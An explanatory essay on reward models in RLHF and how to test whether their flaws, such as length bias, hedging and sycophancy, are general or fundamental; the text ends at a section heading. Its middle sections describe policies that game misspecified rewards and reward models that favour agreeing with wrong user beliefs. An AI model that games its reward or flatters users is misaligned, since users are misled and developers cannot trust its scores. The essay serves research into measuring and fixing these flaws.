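# How to test whether a reward model's flaw is general or fundamental

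## What a reward model is and how it fails

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that stands in for human judgement of that response. Developers of large language models use these scores because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

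Researchers have found reward models that give higher scores to longer responses, or to responses that agree with the user when the user is wrong. Papers often present such a flaw as a limit of reward modelling itself. Whether that is right depends on the flaw's source, which could be the preference data, the way the model computes its score, the language model that training started with, or the reduction of a judgement to one number. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the model produces a score.

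### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, then marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. Some have annotators rank more responses at once, which yields more pairs (a ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36). Others don't use annotators. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and in many datasets another language model chooses the preferred response. Because preferences are relative, both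 responses in a pair may be wrong, and the pair then records only which one the annotator thought was less bad.

To turn pairs into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference of their scores. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

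Take a pair with scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the first response 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

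If the annotator preferred the first response, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises the second response's score relative to the first's until it is eventually higher.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the pair exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0, so a score means nothing on its own. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss doesn't directly constrain how scores for different prompts compare. One number per response also provably cannot represent every pattern of preference.

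The loss also doesn't include the reason for a preference. Suppose annotators picked the longer response in 60 of every 100 pairs because it happened to be more thorough. A reward model that could detect only which response was longer would minimize its loss by scoring that response 0.41 higher, since $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.60$. A real reward model can detect much more than length, but nothing in the loss makes it ignore length once it has detected thoroughness. A spurious feature is a property that changes the reward without making the response better. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use the term "reward misgeneralization" for when a reward model fits such features and then performs badly on responses unlike its training data.

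The standard measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Accuracy is a weak check for spurious features. For example, if longer responses are preferred more often in the test pairs, as in the training pairs, a reward model that relies on length will gain accuracy.

### Kinds of reward model

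Nearly all reward models start from a pretrained language model, called the base model, often after fine-tuning on example responses. They differ in how they get a score from it.

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output head that produces a single score. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and normally uses that list to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The added head instead multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results to get the score. Training changes both the head's weights and the language model. Many people mean this design when they write "reward model".

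An implicit reward model needs no added head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give its score as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the same language model before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become 20 times as probable as it was gets a score of $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.30. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs in this way, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The result is a chatbot and a reward model in one network, and raising the score of a response necessarily raises the probability of generating it.

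A generative judge is a language model that writes a verdict or grade, which is used as the reward. The simplest kind is an ordinary chatbot with no training as a judge. A developer gives it the user's question, two responses and instructions for comparing them. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt of this kind, with instructions to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests that its designers expected these to bias the judge. Other judges grade a single response. In one variant, the developer asks the judge whether the response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues treat this variant as another kind of explicit reward model.

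A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the complete response. Annotators label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the labels. To rank whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores, and the method can affect the ranking. For example, a solution whose steps score 0.90, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90 has a mean of 0.74 but a minimum of 0.20. The step scores can come from an added head, from log-probabilities or from written critiques, so a process reward model may also be explicit, implicit or generative. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns to predict only whether the final answer is correct.

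Surveys differ on which reward models count as "discriminative". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes both explicit and implicit reward models, while *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) puts implicit ones in a separate class. A claim about discriminative reward models therefore includes implicit ones, such as DPO-trained models, under the first scheme but not the second, so it is worth checking which scheme a claim uses before extending it.

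### How developers use the scores

Developers use the reward to train a language model, called the policy, or to select among its outputs. The lightest use is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Data filtering follows the same steps but ends in training. Lambert describes it as rejection sampling. The policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on either the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. The second option requires comparing scores across prompts, which best-of-N doesn't require and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't directly train the reward model to do.

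Reinforcement learning uses the reward most heavily. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's weights so that responses with high scores become more likely, over many thousands of rounds. Since the policy starts as a capable language model that developers do not want to wreck, they subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The objective is

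$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses to prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the average of $\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a reward of 2.0 that has become 20 times as probable as at the start contributes $2.0 - 0.1 \ln 20 \approx 1.7$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but limits how far it can increase the reward.

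The implicit reward model also comes from this objective. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives the log-ratio formula above plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. For example, suppose a reward model's score equals the true quality of a response plus 0.5 for every hundred words. A concise response of 100 words with a quality of 2.0 scores 2.5, while a padded version of 300 words with a quality of 1.7 scores 3.2. Best-of-N will rank the padded version above the better, shorter one, and reinforcement learning will teach the policy to pad.

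*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it does not rank responses in the same order as the true objective would. The paper lists several near-synonyms for reward hacking, including reward gaming, reward overoptimization and specification gaming, and connects them all to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may keep getting better at earning reward on prompts it has never seen, and the problem is that the reward is misspecified.

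A flaw in a reward model is also different from reward hacking by a policy, though papers sometimes treat them as the same. The flaw exists in the scores whether or not anyone optimises against them. Hacking happens only when a policy can find the bad responses that score highly and the penalty is too weak to stop it. So a flaw that looks minor on a fixed set of responses can prove harmful after reinforcement learning, and a large one may do no harm if the policy never produces the responses that trigger it.

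Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because a learned reward can only approximate what people want. Wang and colleagues hypothesise a similar explanation: a reward compresses many criteria into one value, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Even if both are right, it follows only that some gap will remain between the reward and the goal, not that the gap will involve length, flattery or any other particular feature.

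### The flaws that recur

Six flaws come up again and again in the literature, and researchers have measured several kinds across many models. The examples here are invented.

- Length: the score rises with the number of words, whatever the words add. Asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, a response that adds three paragraphs on the history of the thermometer outscores one that just gives 100 °C.
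- Hedging: expressions of doubt move the score, up or down, whether or not the doubt is warranted. "91 is not prime, since it is 7 times 13" and "I believe 91 is not prime, since it is 7 times 13" get clearly different scores.
- Answer position: the place where an answer appears affects the verdict. A generative judge picks the first of two responses, and when the developer swaps them it picks the first again. (An explicit reward model scores one response at a time and has no such order to react to, but its scores can still favour the first option in a multiple-choice list.)
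- Agreement with the user, or sycophancy: a response that endorses the user's stated view gets a higher score than one that corrects it. The user is fairly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and "Yes, that's right" beats "It's actually Canberra".
- The style of particular models: the score depends on whether a response resembles the output of some language model whose responses often won in the training data. Two explanations of photosynthesis are equally good, and the one with that model's habitual headings and cheerful closing offer of help scores higher.
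- Values inherited from the base model: the score reflects leanings that the base model had before any preference training. Two reward models have the same preference pairs but different base models, and on whether to take a job far from one's ageing parents, one scores the response about independence higher and the other the response about family duty.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, review earlier work on length, formatting, style, sycophancy and model identity, and point out that the source of these behaviours remains unclear. Some may come from the annotators. Lambert suggests that sycophancy does, because people like being agreed with and instructions to annotators seldom mention sycophancy. If so, a reward model that rewards agreement has predicted its annotators' choices correctly, and the mistake is treating those choices as the goal. Inherited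 values are different because they are present at the start of training, even if the preference pairs are flawless.

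## What it means to call a flaw general or fundamental

An early attempt to separate fixable flaws from deeper ones came from Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They surveyed the problems of RLHF and labelled each one tractable or fundamental. Developers could address a tractable problem within RLHF by using better methods. To overcome a fundamental one, they would need a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. (One sentence in the paper has it that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", which is evidently a misprint for "could not".)

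### The 2023 labels and later tests

Five of the problems concern the reward model itself:

- One person's values are hard to express as a reward function (fundamental). Better modelling helps, but people's preferences depend on context that the training examples leave out.
- One reward function cannot represent a diverse society (fundamental). In earlier studies, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and a single reward lets the majority win.
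- A reward model can misgeneralise even from correct labels (fundamental). A finite sample cannot perfectly represent an unlimited range of responses.
- Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking (fundamental). As long as the reward has errors, reinforcement learning may find them.
- Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive (tractable). Developers can pay for thorough evaluations.

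Casper and colleagues justify each label in only a sentence or two, and their grounds are weaker than the labels suggest. They call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft", and they describe both misgeneralisation and the difficulty of capturing one person's values as marginal cases. They write that the difficulty of representing a diverse society is a limitation of AI alignment as a whole. If so, abandoning RLHF would not remove it. Sycophancy has no clear label, because it comes up both under a tractable heading, about annotators with biased opinions, and under a fundamental one, about people whom a model can mislead.

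Later work has tested several of these classifications. On the problem of representing a diverse society, *Position* (2025) reports a 2024 proof that no single reward can capture all users. It also reports a method called MaxMin-RLHF, which models several groups of users and optimises for the worst-off group. Since this method is still a form of RLHF, the proof seems to expose a limit of using one reward, which developers can avoid while still using RLHF.

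Whether reward hacking can be avoided depends largely on how it is defined. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates theorems from 2022 showing that, under a mild condition, a finite set of policies always has a useful proxy that cannot be hacked. For a sufficiently large set, the theorems show that a useful proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimisation makes the policy score lower than the reference policy on the true reward. The paper proves that its repaired reward prevents this. Errors can do damage even without hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how a middling score for a bad response can stall training near that response.

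The view of where to evaluate has changed the most. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies repairs that remove one bias from a reward. It proves that no score computed on an audit distribution, meaning a fixed set of prompts and responses, can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem to another bias. This holds even if evaluators know the true reward, so more tests of the same kind would not help. Evaluators can distinguish the two by tracking several biases on the policy-induced distribution, meaning the responses a policy produces after optimisation against the reward. The problem is still tractable, but for a different reason from the one given in 2023.

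Casper and colleagues also classed the policy's biases from pretraining as tractable, because developers can improve base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses controlled training runs to extend the concern to reward models.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) has since used "tractable" in a second sense, for biases that can be reduced by deleting one direction from a reward model's hidden representation. Length, hedging and answer position are tractable in this sense, but sycophancy is not. Better data may still reduce a bias that this method can't, so the result doesn't show that sycophancy is fundamental in the 2023 sense.

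### A scale of claims

Much of the confusion comes from not specifying what a flaw is a flaw of. The scale below sets out the options, though it doesn't come from a published source. In it, "lineage" means the base model or training data that a reward model shares with others.

| The claim covers | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One model | This reward model has the flaw. | The flaw vanishes when someone tests the same model with fresh prompts or another format. |
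| A lineage | Reward models with this base model or this training data have the flaw. | A competent reward model from the lineage lacks it. |
| All current models | Every competent reward model in existence has the flaw. | One competent existing reward model, of any design, lacks it. |
| An approach | Any reward model that fits one score to comparisons will have the flaw. | Someone builds a competent reward model of this kind without it. |
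| Learning from human comparisons at all | Any method that learns from human comparisons will have the flaw. | Any competent method that learns from them lacks it, whether or not it uses scores. |

The word "competent" excludes trivial counterexamples. A reward model that gives every response the same score has no length bias, but it is useless.

A general flaw is one that recurs across architectures, training datasets and tasks in existing reward models. The table gives the strictest version of this claim, which a single exception refutes. The weaker claim that most current models have a flaw requires counting how many do. A fundamental flaw follows from something that every member of a named approach shares, so developers cannot remove it without leaving the approach. A claim that a flaw is fundamental covers reward models that nobody has built yet, which cannot be surveyed. It may also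 cover fewer existing models than a general claim. For example, a limit that comes from fitting one score to comparisons need not apply to an off-the-shelf chatbot used as a generative judge.

### Five conditions for "fundamental"

Five conditions, also proposed here, would together justify the word:

1. Recurrence: the flaw reappears when researchers vary the architecture, the training data, the base model and the task, one at a time.
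2. Resistance to repair: the flaw survives strong attempts to remove it.
3. Persistence with scale: the flaw doesn't shrink as models and datasets grow.
4. Derivation: someone can derive the flaw from a property that the whole approach shares.
5. Removal: the flaw disappears when researchers change that property and keep everything else the same.

Finding the same flaw in several existing reward models is not enough to show that reward modelling itself causes it, because the models have too much in common. Of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, three come from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, and one of those three has the same kind of base model (Llama 3.1 8B) as a fourth. A flaw found in all five could have spread through shared data and base models. Even unrelated reward models learn, directly or indirectly, from people, so they could share a flaw, such as sycophancy,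 that comes from annotators' preferences rather than from reward modelling.

Resistance to repair has a similar weakness as evidence that a flaw is fundamental, since the repair may just have been a poor one. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, but a different repair might do better.

The strongest evidence that a flaw is fundamental comes from deriving it from a design choice and removing it by changing that choice, because together these identify the cause. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that gives each response one score would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible even with more data or a larger network. A model that reads two responses together and predicts which one annotators will prefer can represent all three preferences. This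 argument justifies calling the flaw fundamental to scoring each response with one number, which a survey of even a thousand reward models could not do.

For sycophancy, the available derivation counts against the word. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, considered prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. They compared responses that agree with the user, $y_a$, with responses that correct the user, $y_c$, and defined the average log-odds of annotators preferring agreement:

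$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_a \succ y_c \mid x)}{1 - P(y_a \succ y_c \mid x)}\right]$$

With unlimited data, an unrestricted score function and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when $B$ is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons even when $B$ is negative. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing response with each of ten corrections. They prefer agreement 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B = (9 \times 0.405 - 4.595)/10 \approx -0.09$, so the reward is higher on average for correction.

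The same training method can produce a reward that favours agreement or one that favours correction, depending on the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their derivation uses idealised assumptions, and a real reward model trained on limited data could add its own bias. Still, the derivation supports a claim only about comparisons from annotators who favour agreement, not about every score fitted to comparisons.

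Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses, because that person may hold the misconception it contains. To test this by removing the suspected cause, researchers could collect judgements from the people who wrote the prompts and from independent annotators, then train otherwise identical reward models on each set. If the bias disappeared in the model trained on independent judgements, the cause would be who judged the responses.

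Removal also exposes claims that attribute a flaw to too narrow a cause. Reward hacking follows from optimising an imperfect reward, so it meets the derivation condition. But replacing the learned reward with a hand-written one would not remove the flaw, because hand-written rewards are also imperfect. Casper and colleagues note that learned rewards can reduce hacking compared with hand-written ones. A claim that hacking is fundamental should therefore refer to optimisation against imperfect rewards of any kind.

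### A trend that reversed

Research on language models gives reason for caution about generalising from recurrence and scale. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task asked models to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, which larger models tended to correct. Another redefined a familiar symbol, such as by setting π to 462, and then asked a question that depended on the new definition.

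The evidence was good by the standards above. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. They kept some model series private so that contestants could not tailor tasks to them. For most winning tasks, the decline appeared in the majority of model series. Crowd workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples checked, so faulty answer keys did not explain the decline.

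Larger language models do not always get worse at these tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the released tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance declined steadily on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again at the largest size, and on one it improved throughout. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, performance on the remaining four also became U-shaped or flat.

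The tasks remained unsolved. On several, PaLM's largest version did no better than its smallest, and on some the best model performed near chance. In their later full account, McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the reversals and conclude that scaling trends predict larger models' behaviour less reliably than people had thought. They had proposed causes for the declines, such as a stronger pull towards memorised text, but had no derivation showing that the declines must continue. A flaw that persists across every reward model size now available could likewise diminish in larger models.

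### Writing a claim that a test can refute

"Reward models are sycophantic" is hard to refute because it leaves nearly everything open. A testable claim specifies five things: the population of models, the property, its direction, its size and the tasks. Direction needs stating even when it seems obvious, since length bias favours long responses in some reward models and short ones in others. Here is one way to rewrite the claim:

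> If the user's message suggests a wrong answer to English multiple-choice questions of fact, arithmetic or common sense, any publicly released explicit reward model will score that answer above the correct one on at least 20% of the questions. This counts only questions on which the model scores the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

The population is publicly released explicit reward models, and the property is a shift in preference towards the user's answer after the user suggests it. Restricting the questions to ones the model otherwise gets right matters because favoring the user's answer might be reasonable when the model can't identify the correct one.

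Fein and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their five reward models, which agreed with a wrong suggestion 24%, 31%, 43%, 58% and 63% of the time. All five results fit the claim as written, with its threshold of 20%. If the threshold were 50%, three of them would refute it. None of the results would refute the unquantified claim that "reward models are sycophantic".

The choice of property can reverse the apparent conclusion. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and compared their average scores. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. That is a serious problem for those prompts, but correction had the higher average on most prompts. The result therefore contradicts a claim that reward models usually score agreement higher, but supports a claim that they do so on at least a quarter of prompts.

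A precise claim can still rest on a test that measures something else. The reward model with the 63% rate is an older one based on a model called DeBERTa. It ranked the correct answers first when the user made no suggestion, but preferred those same answers only 60% of the time when the user suggested them. Any suggestion seems to disturb its rankings, so some of that 63% may have little to do with agreeing with the user.

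## Building a test that measures the flaw and not the test format

A badly built test can make every reward model fail in the same way, which looks like a flaw they all share. The clearest example is in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), which turned an ethics benchmark into preference pairs and scored them with five explicit reward models. In the part on utilitarianism, each pair consists of two short situations, one more pleasant than the other. The reward models scored the more pleasant one higher in only 41.7% to 58.5% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and came from three families of base model, so these results could easily be mistaken for evidence that reward models in general can't make this judgement.

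The prompt caused most of the low accuracy. Every pair used the prompt "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the responses to be scored were descriptions of situations. A description doesn't answer that question, so both responses were bad replies. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to "Describe, in the first person, a situation that a person would find pleasant" and kept the same pairs, accuracy rose to between 69.3% and 78.7%.

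The part of the benchmark on commonsense morality had two faults. The prompt had the same problem, and 806 of the 1,560 pairs joined unrelated texts, because the conversion had simply paired neighbouring entries with opposite labels. Ghazaryan and Dönmez built proper pairs from near-duplicate short items and scored those under both prompts:

| Reward model | Original pairs, original prompt | Proper pairs, original prompt | Proper pairs, new prompt |
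|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 99.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54.3% | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 55.7% | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 61.3% | 67.5% | 97.4% |
| InternLM2-7B | 76.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

For four of the five models, changing the prompt made far more difference than using proper pairs. INF-ORM-70B did worse on the proper pairs until the prompt changed.

The new prompt makes the task easier by naming the criterion ("an action that is morally acceptable"). The 99.6% result therefore shows that INF-ORM-70B can recognise an acceptable action when the user requests one, but not that it would favour acceptable actions when the user hasn't mentioned morality. Performance also remained weak on the benchmark's long Reddit posts that have no near-duplicate. The chance that an acceptable post outscored an unacceptable one was 55% to 63% under the original prompt and 58%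 to 66% under the new one.

### Counterfactual pairs that differ in one thing

A counterfactual pair consists of two responses that differ only in the property under test, so any difference in score must come from that property. Edits often change something else as well. WinoGender, a benchmark for gender bias, contains sentences designed to differ only in a pronoun, but replacing "she" with "they" also changes "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that Skywork-8B scored the "they" version higher in 76% of those pairs and in 54% of the others. Part of its apparent preference for gender-neutral language therefore comes from the verb change.

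The simplest safeguard is to check whether the two versions differ in other ways, starting with length. In StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes, one comparison pairs a stereotypical sentence that fits the context with an irrelevant one. The irrelevant sentences were shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced them with irrelevant sentences of matching length, every model still preferred the same type of sentence, so length didn't explain the result.

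Some edits unavoidably affect quality. Putting ten quotation marks on each side of a response keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, and a reward model could reasonably lower the score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies such edits to both responses in a preference pair. Since the edit affects both equally, their ranking should stay the same even if the scores fall.

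When a language model does the editing, its edits need to be checked. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which tested text classifiers, one language model removed a pattern from a text, a program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model confirmed that the correct label still applied. If an edit failed, the first model tried again with feedback. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label. A 6% error rate is tolerable when measuring a large bias but could account for much of a small one.

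Even an edit that passes these checks may leave traces. A language model that removes hedging from a response may also correct a typo or tidy the formatting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this by rewriting each response twice and comparing the two rewrites with each other. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Version | Hedging | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
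| Original response | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite, to remove the hedging | no | no | 1.9 |
| Second rewrite, to put the hedging back | yes | no | 1.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that removing the hedging is worth 0.9. But the first rewrite also lost its typos. Both rewrites have been through the language model, so neither has typos, and the difference between them is 0.3. The other 0.6 came from the tidying. Averaged over $n$ responses that start with the property, where $y'$ is the first rewrite and $y''$ the second, the estimated effect of removing it is

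$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y'_i) - r(x_i, y''_i)\big]$$

Comparing the original with the second rewrite also shows how much the rewriting itself affects the score. Both contain the hedging, so their scores would match if the rewriter changed nothing else, but here they differ by 0.6. The method assumes that the second round of rewriting adds no further polish. If it added polish worth 0.2, the second rewrite would have scored 1.4 without it, and the true effect of removing the hedging would be 0.5.

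### Items the model gets right without the manipulation

A test of sycophancy should count only questions that the reward model gets right when the user doesn't suggest an answer, and the same filter works for tests of other manipulations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez apply this principle to whole models by choosing reward models with high scores on a standard benchmark for their detailed analysis, reasoning that a weak model's failures may only reflect a general lack of ability.

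The filter makes reward models harder to compare. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and one reward model gets 900 right without a suggestion while another gets 600 right, with 560 in common. Testing each model on its own correct answers means comparing them on different questions. Testing both on the 560 shared questions discards 44% of the data and probably leaves the easy questions. A model is likely to favour the correct answer by the widest margin on those, so the filtered test may understate the bias on hard questions. I would treat the filtered figure as the main result but publish the unfiltered one beside it.

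The filter also admits lucky guesses. If a model ranks 200 pairs at random, it will get about 100 right, and these will pass. Any edit that reshuffles its scores, however irrelevant, will reverse about 50 of those 100, which looks like a strong response to the edit. A control edit helps to separate these chance reversals from a real response. For sycophancy, the control could be a neutral remark by the user or a suggestion of the correct answer. The second control is the reason to doubt that the 63% rate Fein and colleagues found in their DeBERTa-based model is pure sycophancy.

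### Win rates instead of raw scores

Reward models score on very different scales. On WinoGender, Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured the average score gap between the female and male versions of sentences about each occupation, ignoring its direction. The gap was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. The first is more than 10,000 times the second, mostly because of the difference in scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 would multiply its apparent bias by 1,000 without changing any rankings.

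A win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the property gets the higher score, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report it as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the win rate. Skywork-8B's value of −1.012 for female against male versions means the female version won about 27% of the time.

A win rate doesn't measure the size of a preference. A reward model that scores the longer response 0.001 higher in every pair has a win rate of 100%, though such a small difference might hardly affect a policy. Researchers could recover some information about size by dividing each score gap by the same model's typical gap between good and bad responses on ordinary preference pairs.

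Very small gaps may also be numerical noise. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same inputs with a different batch size (the number of texts processed together), which should make no difference. This changed between 0.2% and 4.3% of decisions on StereoSet and between 2% and 20% on WinoGender. Any test of a small bias needs such a repeat run, because a manipulation that reverses 10% of decisions means little if rerunning the test reverses just as many.

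### Other templates

Changing a test's prompt can remove an apparent exception as well as an apparent universal flaw. One StereoSet comparison pairs a stereotypical sentence that fits the context with an irrelevant one. When five reward models were given the context with no instruction, four strongly preferred the sentence that fitted, but InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant one in 56% of pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez then added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence. InternLM2-7B's log-odds for the irrelevant sentence fell from 0.234 to −1.926, a win rate of about 13%, and it then resembled the other four. A single competent exception refutes a claim about all current models, so an exception caused by the prompt can be as misleading as a universal flaw caused by the prompt.

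Other results held up better. In the comparison between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, the new instruction changed 13% to 23% of individual decisions, but wherever a model had a preference on gender, profession or race, the direction of that preference stayed the same. The WinoGender results were less stable. Skywork-8B's preference for male versions shrank by more than half, from −1.012 to −0.440, and ArmoRM-8B went from almost no preference (0.033) to a clear preference for male versions (−0.354).

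Researchers should use at least two templates and choose them before looking at results. At least one should resemble an ordinary request to a chatbot, since that is what reward models see in training. If a flaw appears under only one template, researchers should name that template when they report the flaw.

### Shortcuts in the benchmark

A benchmark may contain shortcuts, which are surface patterns that separate preferred from rejected responses without any judgement of quality. Shortcuts can hide a flaw. For example, if the preferred response is usually the longer one, a reward model can score well by favouring length. Shortcuts can also make a model appear to have a flaw it doesn't have, if the pattern favours the wrong response.

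Ravuru and Srivastava search for shortcuts automatically. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One program might check whether a response has more than five list items. The researchers run every program on the data, keep the patterns that are strongly associated with a label, and retest those patterns on held-out data.

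They applied this search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal always marked the preferred response, and the odds of a response being preferred were 161 times as high with this pattern as without it. In the Focus subset, the main patterns were the length and formatting of rejected responses. Markdown headers were informative in the factuality subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. That subset may have no shortcuts, or it may have some that a short program can't express.

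These are correlations in the data, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses them. Their work on text classifiers suggests that a model may not use every such correlation. Of ten patterns they tested from a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier BERT relied on nine and a related classifier, RoBERTa, relied on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of about 10 affected neither. In sentiment datasets, none of the 13 patterns they could test affected the classifier. They explain that words expressing sentiment correlate with the label because sentiment is what the task measures. Apologetic refusals could be a similar case, because when the right response to a dangerous request is to refuse, an apology is often part of the refusal.

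To find out whether reward models use a shortcut, researchers have to break the link between the shortcut and the correct answer. Wu and colleagues did this for the mathematics problems in the original RewardBench, where every correct response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". They swapped the two formats and tested ten leading reward models. Nine lost between 2 and 23 percentage points of accuracy. The tenth, InternLM2-20B, was almost unaffected, so its high accuracy on these problems doesn't depend on the box.

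### What happened when researchers reworded a benchmark

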